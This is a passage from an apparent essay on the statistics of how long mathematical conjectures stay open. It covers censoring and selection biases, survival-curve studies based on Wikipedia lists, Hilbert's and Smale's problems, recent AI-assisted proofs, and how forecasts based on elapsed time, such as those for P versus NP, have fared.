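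The effect of open problems on precision depends on their ages. Suppose first that all the problems have the same age, so every open one is censored at the same point. The information matrix that Makalic and Schmidt give for this case implies that, with d solved problems, the standard error rises from 0.78k/√d when none are open to 0.93k/√d when half are, and approaches k/√d when nearly all are. For 60 solved problems at k = 1, these standard errors are 0.10, 0.12 and at most 0.13. The error is lowest when none are open because the 60 solved problems are then the whole list and show the full range of waits. Adding open problems to a fixed number of solved ones does not destroy information.

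The loss is smaller if the open problems have widely different ages. It disappears when the hazard is constant and the supply of new problems grows exponentially. The standard error is then 0.78/√d, where d is the number of solved problems, however many are still open. A researcher with 60 solved conjectures and an ordinary spread of ages among the open ones can therefore expect a standard error between 0.10 and 0.13.

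All this assumes that a Weibull curve is roughly right, and a list of conjectures may be too short to test that. Makalic and Schmidt tried to distinguish Weibull data from lognormal data, whose hazard rate first rises and then falls. With 50 complete waits, a standard criterion picked the right family 90% of the time. When half of the 50 were censored, that fell to 70%.

The generalized Pareto distribution suits the Lindy question better. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (Belzile, Davison and colleagues, 2021) uses it to study the death rates of people over 105. Its hazard rate is 1/(σ + ξt), which is constant if ξ = 0 and falls over time if ξ is positive. For positive ξ this is the same curve as the gamma mixture of easy and hard problems, and ξ = 1 gives a median remaining wait equal to the problem's age plus a constant. The value of ξ stays the same if the curve starts at a later age, such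 as 20 years, so a researcher can leave out early years with poor records. With 60 complete waits, the standard error of ξ is about 0.13 if the rate is constant and 0.26 if ξ = 1, so a full Lindy pattern should be easy to tell from a constant rate, but a mild decline could go unnoticed.

### Delayed entry and forgotten problems

Most conjectures become well known only after resisting a few attempts, so one that is settled within two years may never reach a list. Because problems enter the list some time after they are posed, which is called delayed entry, the list misses quickly solved problems. Suppose the researcher still counts each listed problem as at risk from the day it was posed. The risk set at young ages is then full of problems that are listed only because they were not solved at those ages, which makes the early solution rate look too low.

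The same mistake produced a finding that Academy Award winners live almost four years longer than less successful actors. Alligon and colleagues explain that the winners had to live long enough to win, and that a reanalysis found no significant difference. They also simulated delayed entry, with 42% of cases having their event too early to be recorded. Ignoring the delayed entry raised the estimated median from 25 to 31.

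When the date a problem joined the list is known, the correction is simply to add the problem to the risk set at its age on that date. Hong, Meeker and McCalley (2009), in *Prediction of remaining life of power transformers*, had to make this correction for an American energy company whose records began in 1980. Transformers installed before 1980 were in the data only if they had survived until then, so each counted only from its age in 1980. In a Weibull fit, the equivalent correction divides the likelihood contribution of a problem that joined the list at age u by S(u), the chance of staying open that long.

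Suppose the list of ten invented conjectures began in 1950 and included only problems still open then or posed later. A and D would be missing. Counting the other eight from when they were posed gives a rate of 0.6% up to age 50 and 1.0% after that. Counting B, C, E and F only from their ages in 1950 (80, 60, 25 and 10) gives 1.1% and 1.2%, close to the rates for the full list.

Old unsolved problems can also be missing from the list. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, suggests that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody has solved it. The missing problems would have added years of waiting at high ages but no solutions, so without them the estimated rate at those ages is too high. For example, if a large batch of conjectures posed a century ago had a constant solution rate of 1% a year, and half of those still open have been forgotten,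 the apparent rate would climb from 1.2% in the first year to 2% at age 100. Adjusting the risk set cannot correct this, because nobody knows how many problems are missing.

Delayed entry lowers the estimated solution rate for problems that have been open a short time, and forgetting raises it for those open a long time, so both make a Lindy effect harder to detect. If a study of a list with these faults finds a constant rate, the true rate may well be falling.

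### Errors that create a false Lindy effect

Other errors work in the opposite direction. A solved conjecture becomes a theorem, and editors may remove it from a list of conjectures. If half of the solved problems in the century-old batch disappear, the apparent rate falls from 0.7% in the first year to 0.5% at age 100, although the true rate is 1% throughout. The apparent rate falls with age because the missing problems shrink the risk set more at young ages than at old ones.

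Mistakes about whether a problem is still open have a similar effect. According to Sawhney and Sellke in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), "open" on Bloom's site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and failed to find one. Some problems listed as open may therefore already be solved, and their years of waiting would still be counted. Including conjectures whose authors already had a nearly finished proof makes the early rate too high, which is the opposite of the error from delayed entry.

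The table applies several of these errors to the ten conjectures. With so few problems, only the direction of each change matters.

| Data used | Rate up to age 50 | Rate after age 50 | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1.1% | 1.0% | about level |
| Solved problems only | 2.1% | 3.1% | rising |
| List begun in 1950, delayed entry ignored | 0.6% | 1.0% | rising |
| B (open since 1870) forgotten | 1.3% | 2.0% | rising |
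| C (solved after 95 years) removed | 1.3% | 0.6% | falling |
| C mistakenly listed as open | 1.1% | 0.4% | falling |

Pooling problems from different eras can also produce a decline in the estimated rate. Only problems posed before 1926 can have reached the age of 100 by 2026. If these are harder than recent ones, the late part of the curve covers only hard problems while the early part covers a mixture, so the pooled rate falls even if each era's rate is constant and no single problem's chances fall. Hong and colleagues had a similar difficulty with transformers, because engineers had built the older ones more sturdily. They split the data by installation date and found a shape of about 2 for the old group and 5 for the new. A researcher could likewise compare conjectures posed in the same half-century, though each group would then contain fewer of them.

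Even the correct adjustment for delayed entry can mislead when there is little data. One manufacturer in the transformer study had 28 units, of which 27 predated the records and only six had failed. The fitted shape was 0.51, which implies a steeply falling failure rate, although transformer insulation is known to wear out with age. Hong and colleagues attributed this to the extremely heavy truncation and left that group out of the fit. The Kaplan-Meier curve has the same weakness. If only two problems are on the list at age 3 and somebody solves one, the curve drops by half, and every later value is half what it would have been. *Estimating Baseline Survival Function in the Proportional Hazards Model Under Monotone Hazards* found large errors of this kind in simulations with few cases at risk early on. Starting the curve at a later age avoids these errors but gives no information about the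 earlier years.

The worst case is a list on which inclusion depends on age in an unknown way. Belzile and colleagues rejected a well-known list of very old people because it had no fixed rule for whom to include. Lists of famous conjectures have much the same defect. A researcher can say which way each bias is likely to push the estimate, but usually not how far, so the net effect is uncertain when biases push in opposite directions.

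### Why a growing supply makes waits look exponential

If mathematicians pose more problems every year, most existing problems are recent, and any recent problem that has been solved must have been solved after a short wait. Hisano and Sornette showed how strongly this can distort a histogram of solved problems.

Let the number of new problems in year s be r₀e^(as), where a is the growth rate, and let f(t) be the density of waits, the same for every year of posing. In year N, a researcher collects all the solved problems. One with a wait of t years can be among them only if somebody posed it in year N − t or earlier, so the number with that wait is

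f(t) ∫₋∞^(N−t) r₀e^(as) ds = (r₀/a)e^(aN) · e^(−at)f(t).

The terms before the dot do not depend on t, so the observed waits follow f(t) multiplied by e^(−at), provided the growth goes back further than the longest waits. Hisano and Sornette estimate a at about 2% a year for their conjectures. At that rate, a 100-year wait is under-represented by a factor of 7 compared with a very short one, and a 300-year wait by a factor of 400.

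If the supply of problems grows by 2% a year and the true hazard is a constant 1% a year, the solved problems' waits still look exponential, but with a rate of 3%, and they average 33 years instead of 100. If f has a heavy tail, the factor e^(−at) shrinks much faster than f at long waits, so it determines the shape there. In the gamma pool used earlier, the median remaining wait is always the problem's age plus 36 years. The table compares that pool's true solution rate with the rate someone would infer from the solved problems alone, again with 2% annual growth in supply.

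| Age | True solution rate | Rate inferred from solved problems |
|---|---|---|
| New | 2.75% | 5.9% |
| 100 years | 0.73% | 3.2% |
| 200 years | 0.42% | 2.7% |
| 300 years | 0.30% | 2.5% |

Between ages 100 and 300, the true rate falls by more than half, while the inferred rate falls by about a fifth and is levelling off towards 2%, the growth rate of the supply of problems. In a list with only a few waits of more than a century, nobody could distinguish this slow decline from the constant rate of an exponential. A histogram of solved problems that looks exponential is therefore not evidence against a Lindy effect.

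A correct Kaplan-Meier estimate escapes the distortion because it divides by the number at risk. By year N, the number of problems that have been observed to reach age t still open is (r₀/a)e^(aN) · e^(−at)S(t), by the same integral with S(t) in place of f(t). Dividing the solutions at age t by the problems at risk gives

e^(−at)f(t) / e^(−at)S(t) = f(t)/S(t) = h(t).

When the number of problems posed each year grows, long waits become rarer among the solved problems. Old problems become rarer by the same proportion in the risk set, which is the set of problems still unsolved at a given age, so the growth doesn't bias the estimated solution rate. This requires the list to include open problems, and problems from every year to have the same hazard rate at the same age.

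Epidemiologists know this distortion from tracing infections to their sources during a growing outbreak. They find too many short intervals between infections because most of the possible sources are recent cases. Britton and Scalia Tomba (2019), in *Estimation in emerging epidemics*, derive the same factor, e^(−rt), where r is the epidemic's growth rate. Multiplying the observed density by e^(rt) undoes the distortion in principle, so a list of solved conjectures would be usable if the growth rate were known. But this gives the few longest waits very large weights. At 2% growth, one conjecture solved after 300 years would count as much as 400 solved almost at once. Britton and Scalia Tomba prefer to assume a family of curves and correct its parameters.

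In *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024) recommend following cases forward from the first event instead, and adjusting for those whose second event has not happened yet. For conjectures, that means starting with all those posed in a given period and keeping the open ones in the risk set. They also warn against adding a correction for growth, because correcting twice makes the waits look too long.

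## What do lists of mathematical conjectures show?

Only three studies have used the dates of real conjectures to estimate how long they stay open. The two larger studies both found a roughly constant solution rate of between 0.6% and 1% a year. This seems to count against the Lindy view that the rate falls as a problem ages, but neither study had enough old problems to rule out such a fall, and gaps in their lists tend to hide one.

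### Eighteen solved problems

In December 2010 Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland published a forecast in *New Scientist* for the P versus NP problem, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Arbesman and Courtland based the forecast on the distribution of how long 18 solved mathematical problems had stayed open, according to Hisano and Sornette.

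One reader objected on the magazine's website that the method looked only at problems "that actually were solved". A letter in the magazine the following February objected that applying one distribution to several centuries assumes the process stayed the same, although the number of mathematicians has grown and their tools have improved.

The first objection alone disqualifies the 18 problems as a test of the Lindy effect, because a sample of only solved problems can hide a falling solution rate. The sample is also small. Even if the 18 had been a complete list, a test would have an 80% chance of detecting a falling rate only if the Weibull shape parameter were about 0.6 or lower.

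### 144 conjectures from Wikipedia

Hisano and Sornette wanted a larger sample that included open problems. They took Wikipedia's list of conjectures and looked up the year each one was stated and, if it had been solved, the year it was proved or refuted. This gave them 144 conjectures with usable dates, of which 60 had been solved by January 2012 and 84 were still open. They conceded that they could not show the list was representative, but thought it better to use the available data than to do nothing.

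Between 1850 and 2000, the number of conjectures on the list grew by about 2% a year. World population, which Hisano and Sornette used as a rough stand-in for the number of mathematicians, grew at a similar pace. The number of solutions grew faster, by 3.5% a year. If the number of conjectures had been growing steadily for long enough and the solution rate had stayed constant, solutions and conjectures would have grown at the same pace, so the faster growth in solutions is a hint that the solution rate rose over the period.

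The paper plots one curve for the share of solved conjectures that took longer than t years and another for the share of open conjectures older than t years, rather than computing a Kaplan-Meier curve. When new problems arrive at a steady pace, the number of open problems of a given age is proportional to the share of problems still unsolved at that age, so the steepness of the open curve at any age is proportional to the height of the solved curve. (The printed formula swaps the two curves, which makes no difference if the waits are exponential.) The curves coincide if and only if the solution rate is constant. This remains true when the supply of problems grows exponentially.

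On the full list, the curves for solved and open conjectures did not coincide. The open curve also lay above an exponential falling at 2% a year, which should have been impossible given the growth in supply. Hisano and Sornette concluded that many conjectures with moderate waits were missing. They then removed all waits shorter than 20 years, solved or open, which left 42 solved conjectures and 80 open ones. Both curves then lay on the 2% line, apart from the four longest waits, and raising the cut-off further changed little. They took the agreement as confirmation that long waits are roughly exponential.

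The cut removed 18 solved conjectures but only four open ones, so 5% of the open conjectures were less than 20 years old. With 2% growth and a 1% solution rate, the figure should have been 45%. Recent conjectures had evidently not had time to become famous enough for the list.

### Does the 2% line support an exponential law?

Curves that lie on the 2% line are poor evidence for a constant solution rate. If the rate were constant, both curves should fall at the growth rate of the supply (2%) plus the solution rate (1%), or 3% a year on Hisano and Sornette's own figures. If they fell at 2%, growth in supply would account for the whole decline, and the solution rate for old conjectures would have to be close to zero, which would suggest a strong Lindy effect.

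In practice nobody could see the difference on a graph of this kind. A curve that falls at 3% a year from age 20 crosses one that falls at 2% a year from age 0 at age 60, and at age 100 the first is at 9% and the second at 14%. The 2% rate mostly reflects the growing supply.

The agreement between the two curves is a better argument, because only a constant rate produces it, but it is weak evidence in a sample this small. A gamma pool of easy and hard problems in which the median remaining wait is the problem's age plus 48 years, a full Lindy pattern, would with 2% growth produce the same ratio of 42 solved problems to 80 open ones. Among waits longer than 20 years, 31% of the solved ones and 42% of the open ones would exceed 50 years, whereas a constant 1% rate would put both figures at 41%. The Lindy pool's gap of 11 percentage points has a standard error of 9 points at this sample size,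 so the curves could easily seem to coincide even if the rate were not constant.

The estimate of 1% a year has little to do with the shape of the curves either. If everything grows at 2% a year, the stock of solved problems grows each year by 2% of itself, and these additions must come from the open problems. The average solution rate is therefore

k = 2% × (solved/open) = 2% × 42/80 = 1.05% a year.

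This holds whether the rate falls with age or not. The full list of 60 solved and 84 open conjectures would give 1.4%.

The published counts allow a rough comparison of young and old problems. The 122 conjectures that passed age 20 account for 2,440 years open before that age, and the other 22 add a few hundred at most. Eighteen conjectures were solved before age 20, or about 0.7% a year. Another 42 were solved after age 20, at a rate of 0.7% a year if the curves fall at 2% a year or 1.0% if they fall at 3%. So the list shows no sign that the rate falls with age, but delayed entry could have hidden a fall.

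### Four distributions and one set of data

Hisano and Sornette also tested which distributions could have produced their curves. They simulated lists of conjectures in which the rate of new conjectures grew 2% a year, and drew each conjecture's time to solution from one of four families of distributions. For each family, they chose the parameters that best fit the observed curves while reproducing the ratio of 42 solved to 80 open conjectures.

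The best-fitting exponential distribution had a constant solution rate of 1% a year. In the fitted lognormal, the rate rises at first and then falls towards zero, and in the fitted inverse Gaussian it settles at about 1.6% a year. The Burr type III has a very heavy tail, so its rate keeps falling roughly in proportion to 1/age. Distributions with an exponential tail seemed to fit slightly better, but Hisano and Sornette found the differences were not significant.

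They preferred the exponential distribution because it was the simplest. The choice matters a great deal to anyone asking about the Lindy effect. The table gives the chance of a solution in the next 50 years under each distribution they fitted.

| Age of the problem | Exponential | Lognormal | Inverse Gaussian | Burr type III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 39% | 43% | 59% | 37% |
| 100 years | 39% | 32% | 67% | 16% |
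| 300 years | 39% | 20% | 63% | 7% |

For a 300-year-old conjecture, the forecasts differ by a factor of nine. Two of the four distributions have a clear Lindy effect over these ages, and the data could not exclude them.

The exponential model fits the longest waits poorly, and about half a dozen solved conjectures departed noticeably from it. Fermat's Last Theorem took 357 years to prove, from 1637 to 1994, by the dates in Trefethen's *Reflections on the Millennium Problems* (2026). With 2% growth and a 1% solution rate, only about one solved problem in 45,000 would have taken that long. Hisano and Sornette suspected that the growth assumption was at fault, which is reasonable because they had fitted it to the years after 1850. But a solution rate that falls as a problem ages would also produce more very long waits than the model predicts.

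Overall, they judged that the process had changed too much over the centuries, and that they had too little data, "to allow for a meaningful conclusion". They published the paper in *The Mathematical Intelligencer* in 2013 under the more cautious title *Challenges to the Assessment of Time-to-Proof of Mathematical Conjectures*. People who quote the 1% figure as a finding tend to leave out that judgment. The claim in the paper is only that the authors "cannot really reject" a constant 1% rate.

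### AI Impacts' survival curve

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, used the better method. In 2014 its researchers collected conjectures from Wikipedia, with the dates they were proposed and resolved. In 2020 they checked which had changed status and published the result in April. Bergal reports that the Kaplan-Meier curve was close to an exponential with a half-life of 117 years, equivalent to a constant solution rate of 0.59% a year.

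The growing supply of conjectures does not distort a Kaplan-Meier estimate, so a straight line on a logarithmic plot is evidence here, though it was not for Hisano and Sornette. But the fit was crude. The researchers used a spreadsheet function that fits a straight line to the logarithms of the curve's heights and gives every point equal weight, even though the points at high ages depend on very few problems.

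The researchers also had to drop the last point, at 750 years, because the curve reached zero there and zero has no logarithm. Bergal notes that the point still looks reasonably close to the fitted line, which is right in that a half-life of 117 years leaves only 1.2% of problems open at age 750. But a Kaplan-Meier curve reaches zero only when the longest wait on the list ends in a solution, so the list cannot have contained any open problem older than 750 years. Mathematicians sometimes trace the still-open question of whether odd perfect numbers exist to ancient Greece. If the list had included that one problem with that date, the curve would not have reached zero.

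A Lindy curve could look much like the fitted exponential for a long time. The next table compares the exponential with a gamma pool that has the same median. In the gamma pool, the median remaining wait is always the problem's age plus 117 years.

| Age | Still open: constant 0.59% a year | Still open: Lindy pool |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 74% | 70% |
| 100 years | 55% | 54% |
| 200 years | 31% | 37% |
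| 300 years | 17% | 28% |
| 400 years | 9% | 23% |

The curves stay within about four percentage points of each other up to age 100. With 150 conjectures, the standard error at age 50 would be about that large even if none were censored. Only problems open for two centuries or more can distinguish the curves, and Bergal warns that the last hundred years of the estimated curve contain few data points.

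Besides people forgetting old unsolved conjectures, Bergal names two other ways memory could distort the result. People may remember very recent solutions better than earlier ones. Conjectures may also be better known because they were especially hard to solve, which would make the estimated rate too low for conjectures in general. AI Impacts therefore limits its claim to problems "remembered as a notable conjecture".

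The 2020 update can't have added much information. A list with 84 open conjectures, as many as Hisano and Sornette had, would gain about three solutions in six years if 0.59% were solved each year. If the researchers overlooked two of those solutions when they checked the list, they would have missed most of the new information.

The two studies should not count as independent support for a constant rate, since both drew on Wikipedia at nearly the same time. The gap between 0.59% and 1% may come from differences in method. Hisano and Sornette's estimate is proportional to the assumed growth in supply, and it would match AI Impacts' figure if growth were 1.1% a year instead of 2%. A solution rate that falls with age could also explain the gap, because a line fitted to the points of a survival curve weights old problems heavily.

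### Do Gott's rule and the 1% model contradict each other?

The computer scientists Richard Lipton and Ken Regan noticed that a constant solution rate is hard to reconcile with Gott's argument. In *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (2019), they consider a conjecture that has been open for 87 years. Gott's rule gives a 75% chance that it stays open for at least another 29 years, a third of its current age. A solution rate of 1% a year gives nearly the same chance, 0.99²⁹, or just under 75%. The two estimates diverge for older conjectures. At age 300, Gott's rule gives a 75% chance of at least another 100 years, while the constant rate gives 37%. Lipton and Regan conclude that one or both lines of reasoning must be invalid.

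The two models agree at age 87 only because Lipton and Regan used the 75% statement. If they had used the median remaining wait, the models would have agreed at age 69. For conjectures younger than the age of agreement, Gott's rule predicts a shorter wait than the constant rate does. It gives a 10-year-old conjecture a 75% chance of staying open at least another 3.3 years, while the constant rate gives 97%.

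Both models can be right at once because Gott's rule, as Caves pointed out, holds only for someone who doesn't know the problem's age. Suppose that problems arrive at a steady pace and are solved at a constant rate of 1% a year. Of all the problems open on a given day, 75% will stay open for at least another third of their current age, as Gott's rule predicts. But the figure is 89% for problems younger than 87 years and 56% for older ones. Lipton and Regan set aside whether the observer comes at a random moment, but say that the conflict applies to every observer past the 87-year mark. Those observers have been selected by the problem's age, so Gott's assumption does not hold for them.

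The assumption of a steady supply of problems also matters. If the supply grows by 2% a year, most open problems are young, and 90% of all open problems, rather than 75%, will stay open for at least another third of their current age. Three-quarters will stay open for longer than they already have, even though each problem's chance of being solved in a given year stays constant.

Lipton and Regan add that a rate of 2% fits Hisano and Sornette's data even better once the short waits are gone, which would bring the conflict forward to age 43. But they mistake the growth rate of the supply of conjectures, which is 2%, for the solution rate, which is still 1% in the same model.

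So there is no logical contradiction, but the two models still make different predictions about old problems. If Gott's rule holds at each age separately, 75% of conjectures older than 87 years should stay open for at least another third of their current age. If each conjecture instead has a constant 1% chance of being resolved each year, only 56% should. About 45 such conjectures from a list fixed long enough ago would usually be enough to tell the two apart, but the famous historical lists contain far fewer.

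### Lists that someone fixed in advance

A list of problems drawn up on a known date, before anyone could know which would be solved, avoids the distortions of memory. The best-known example is the 23 problems that the German mathematician David Hilbert published in 1900. Twenty remain after excluding the fourth and twenty-third, which are too vague to have a definite solution, and the sixth, which is partly about physics.

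Even for these, the count depends on what counts as an answer. Mathematicians agree that nine of the 20 are settled. Five more are in dispute, including the first, the continuum hypothesis. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute it. Dates can also be ambiguous. Josip Plemelj answered the twenty-first problem positively in 1908, but in 1989 Andrei Bolibrukh found a counterexample to a stricter version. In the table, the strict count includes only the nine agreed solutions and uses 1989 for the twenty-first problem. The generous count includes all 14 and uses 1908.

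| Period | Strict: solved by the end | Strict: yearly rate | Generous: solved by the end | Generous: yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1925 | 1 | 0.2% | 2 | 0.4% |
| 1926–1950 | 4 | 0.7% | 6 | 1.0% |
| 1951–1975 | 7 | 0.8% | 12 | 2.3% |
| 1976–2000 | 9 | 0.6% | 13 | 0.5% |
| 2001–2026 | 9 | 0% | 14 | 0.6% |

Over the whole period, the rate is 0.5% a year on the strict count and just under 1% on the generous one. Hilbert compiled his list without hindsight, so it is reassuring that its average is about the same as in the two Wikipedia studies. But he chose his problems for their importance, so he presumably passed over many easy ones.

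The rates in the table rise until 1975 and then fall, but with so few solutions, neither count departs significantly from a constant rate. Even a clear pattern would be hard to interpret, because all the problems joined the list in the same year. The rate after 50 to 75 years on the list is also the rate for 1951 to 1975, so the list can't be used to separate the effect of a problem's age from that of better tools or a larger profession.

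The rate at which mathematicians solve problems can depend heavily on the calendar year. In 1998 the American mathematician Steve Smale proposed 18 problems for the next century. Two of them, a model of market prices and a question about the limits of intelligence, are too open-ended to count. By the end of 2025 mathematicians had fully settled three of the other 16, a rate of 0.8% a year. In 2026 alone, AI systems and the people working with them settled at least three more.

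In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim from 1939 about when a polynomial map can be reversed. Other mathematicians had verified it by the next morning (Fortune, 2026). The two-dimensional case remains open. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes two more results, from 20 November. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster settled the Navier-Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, and Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check each step, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that it passes several checkers. A few days later OpenAI announced a proof for a fourth problem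 on Smale's list, about linear programming.

If each of the 13 remaining problems had kept its 0.8% chance, independently of the others, the probability of three or more solutions in one year would have been about one in 7,000. The chances were not independent, since Alpöge took part in all three of the solutions before OpenAI's announcement, and all three came from the same kind of tool. This dependence counts against any model in which a problem's age determines its solution rate. The Riemann hypothesis was 167 years old. At that age, the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule and AI Impacts' constant rate both give a 0.6% chance of a solution within a year, so its proof can't favour one over the other.

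In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, some of which are also on Smale's list. By the end of 2025 only the Poincaré conjecture had been solved, a rate of 0.7% a year. Trefethen wrote in August 2026 that the other six were still open. The Riemann hypothesis and the Navier-Stokes problem have since been solved, bringing the total to three, although the institute has not yet officially recognised the new solutions.

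### Newer data

Nobody appears to have repeated either Wikipedia study with better data. The MaRDI portal, a database of mathematical research, lists just one work that cites Hisano and Sornette. Several newer collections contain dates, but each lacks something that a survival analysis needs.

*Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) includes a table of conjectures proved since 1960, among them the Burnside conjecture, which took 60 years, and the Adams conjecture, which took eight. Because the table leaves out conjectures that are still open, it has the same fault as Arbesman and Courtland's 18 problems.

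*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* covers far more problems. It has 717 records of named open problems, drawn from mathematics papers from March to August 2026 that disclosed a substantive use of AI, and classifies 71% as fully resolved. Only 329 records include the year the problem was posed. Of these, 68 are for problems posed before 1990, and at least 50 of the 68 (74%) are classified as fully resolved. In these papers, old problems were settled about as often as the rest.

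That is not a solution rate, because people mostly write a paper when they have a result, so the thousands of old problems on which AI made no progress are missing from the data. Some of the dates are also misleading. The table dates its oldest entry, the Ramanujan-Nagell theorem, to 1913 and marks it as proved with the help of AI, but Trygve Nagell had already proved it in 1948. Borsuk's problem, from 1933, appears as newly disproved, although Jeff Kahn and Gil Kalai refuted the general conjecture in 1993. A study that used these two records as listed would overstate how long both problems stayed open.

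The forecaster Nuño Sempere built a more promising list. For *Math conjectures and their probabilities of survival* (2022), he took the problems that Wikipedia listed as unsolved on 1 November 2022, estimated when each was first conjectured, and recorded why he rejected some of them. Because the list has a fixed date and its problems differ widely in age, anyone can track which ones mathematicians solve afterwards and compare the solution rates of older and newer problems. It gave no solution rate when he compiled it, since all its problems were still open.

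## How have forecasts made from elapsed time turned out?

Few forecasts based on a problem's age have reached their target dates. Two of them gave P versus NP roughly an even chance of being solved by 2024, and it is still open. Another forecast, covering 206 conjectures, reached its first checkpoint in late 2025, but nobody appears to have published how many had been solved.

### P versus NP by 2024

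Arbesman and Courtland used their 18 solved problems to estimate, in December 2010, that P versus NP had about a 50% chance of being solved by 2024. In 2012, Hisano and Sornette used their own rate of 1% a year and put the chance at 41%. They called the earlier figure "rather optimistic" but of the right order of magnitude. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes the problem as still open in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, published in Computational Complexity on 3 December 2026.

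The 41% seems to answer a different question from the one Hisano and Sornette asked. P versus NP dates from 1971, so it would be 53 years old in 2024, and at 1% a year

1 − e^(−0.01 × 53) = 1 − e^(−0.53) = 41%.

This is the chance that someone solves a new problem within 53 years, but P versus NP had already been open for 41 years by 2012. If the rate of solution is constant, only the 12 years from 2012 to 2024 affect the chance of a solution by 2024, which was therefore 1 − e^(−0.12), or 11%. If Arbesman and Courtland's 50% is just the share of their 18 problems solved within 53 years, it also wrongly includes the 41 years that had already passed.

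The paper describes the calculation a little differently, as using the 1% rate "together with" exponential growth in the number of mathematicians. In its model, however, that growth only affects how many new conjectures appear each year, so it doesn't change the chance that an existing conjecture is solved. The simple formula without growth gives 41%, but letting the solution rate itself grow by 2% a year does not. If the rate was 1% in 2012 and grew from there, the chance of a solution by 2024 was 13%. Counting from 1971, the chance was 61% if the rate started at 1%, and 34% if it reached 1% only in 2012. To get 41% from the last 12 years alone, the rate would have had to grow by more than 20% a year.

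The time-invariant version of Laplace's rule would have given P versus NP a 12/53, or 23%, chance of being solved between 2012 and 2024. The constant rate gave 11%. Since nobody solved it, the evidence favours the constant rate, but only by 89 to 77. Someone who thought the two models equally likely in 2012 should now give the constant rate a 53% chance of being the right one. If they had instead compared the constant rate with the 50% forecast, again starting from equal odds, they should now give it only 64%. Reliably distinguishing an 11% chance from a 23% chance would take about 90 problems of the same age, each followed for 12 years.

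Age-based forecasts made when P versus NP was young would have done worse. *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* applies Gott's rule to the moments when Lipton and Regan, who wrote it, first heard of the problem. Regan heard of it in 1979, when it was eight years old, and the rule would have given a 75% chance of a solution by 2003. Lipton heard of it within months, perhaps weeks, of its publication, and by 2019 the problem had stayed open longer than the rule would have predicted with 99.9% confidence. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of a solution between 1979 and 2003 was 21%, so the fact that the problem was still open in 2003 favours the constant rate over Gott's rule by about three to one. But people write about P versus NP because it has stayed open for so long, and it would not have prompted this exercise if it had been solved in 1973. Lipton and Regan also concede that Lipton's early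 encounter was far from random.

Over the next ten years, the time-invariant rule gives P versus NP a 15% chance of being solved, and a constant 1% rate gives 10%. Specialists disagree far more than that. Fortnow doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, because he knows of no good approach. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that Scott Aaronson, also a computer scientist, now feels that a proof of P ≠ NP is "not far". Anthropic and OpenAI had just published proofs of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, which researchers have considered a warm-up to P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, according to *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). An elapsed-time prior cannot reflect such a result, because the result doesn't change the problem's age.

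### A forecast for 206 conjectures

Sempere's *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace’s rule of succession performs* makes a testable forecast from his late-2022 list of open conjectures. It treats each calendar year as one trial, so Laplace's rule gives a conjecture that has been open for n years a chance of m/(n+m+1) of being solved within the next m years. For a conjecture from 1970, the chance over three years is 3/56, or 5.4%. His code, *Calculating the Laplace probability for unsolved mathematical conjectures*, computes this chance for each of the 206 conjectures, then simulates the whole list 10,000 times to estimate the likely range for the number solved.

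The table compares his forecast with two constant rates, the 1% that Hisano and Sornette could not reject and the 0.59% that Bergal reported from AI Impacts' survival curve. Each cell gives the expected number of solutions, with a 90% range in brackets.

| Years from late 2022 | Laplace's rule | Constant 1% a year | Constant 0.59% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.7 (6–16) | 6.1 (2–10) | 3.6 (1–7) |
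| 5 | 17.2 (11–24) | 10.0 (5–15) | 6.0 (2–10) |
| 10 | 31.2 (23–40) | 19.6 (13–27) | 11.8 (7–18) |

Laplace's rule predicts nearly twice as many solutions as the 1% rate and about three times as many as the 0.59% rate. The rule gives older problems a lower chance of being solved, but its rate for a 54-year-old problem is still about 1.8% a year. Over three years that gives a 5.2% chance, which is also the rule's average across the problems.

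Sempere wrote that he would become more sceptical of the rule if the count fell outside a 99% interval. Even a careful count after three years might not have settled much by a similar standard. His published 98% interval for three years runs from 4 to 18. The count would fall below 4 about half the time if the true rate were 0.59% a year, and 14% of the time if it were 1%. After ten years, when the interval runs from 20 to 43, the chances of falling below it rise to 98% and 50%.

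### The missing three-year count

Sempere planned to check after three, five and ten years. The three-year mark passed in November 2025, or at the start of December by the date in his code, but neither he nor anyone else appears to have published a result for it.

News of famous solutions isn't enough to establish the three-year total, because a solution counts only if its problem is in Sempere's file. He left out problems without a full Wikipedia article or a long enough section in another one, the page's supplementary lists, and many of the conjectures about prime numbers. No solution can yet be matched to the file with a confirmed date, so the total remains unknown. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 came too late to count, even if that problem is among the 206.

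Whoever does the count will also have to decide whether to include partial solutions. In 2025, for example, mathematicians settled the three-dimensional case of the Kakeya conjecture, which is about sets that contain a line segment in every direction. The full conjecture covers every dimension. If the conjecture is on the list, counting this case as a solution would add one to the total, and the total expected from the constant rates is only four to six. Sempere did specify one rule in advance: a conjecture found to have been solved before November 2022 should be removed, not counted as a success.

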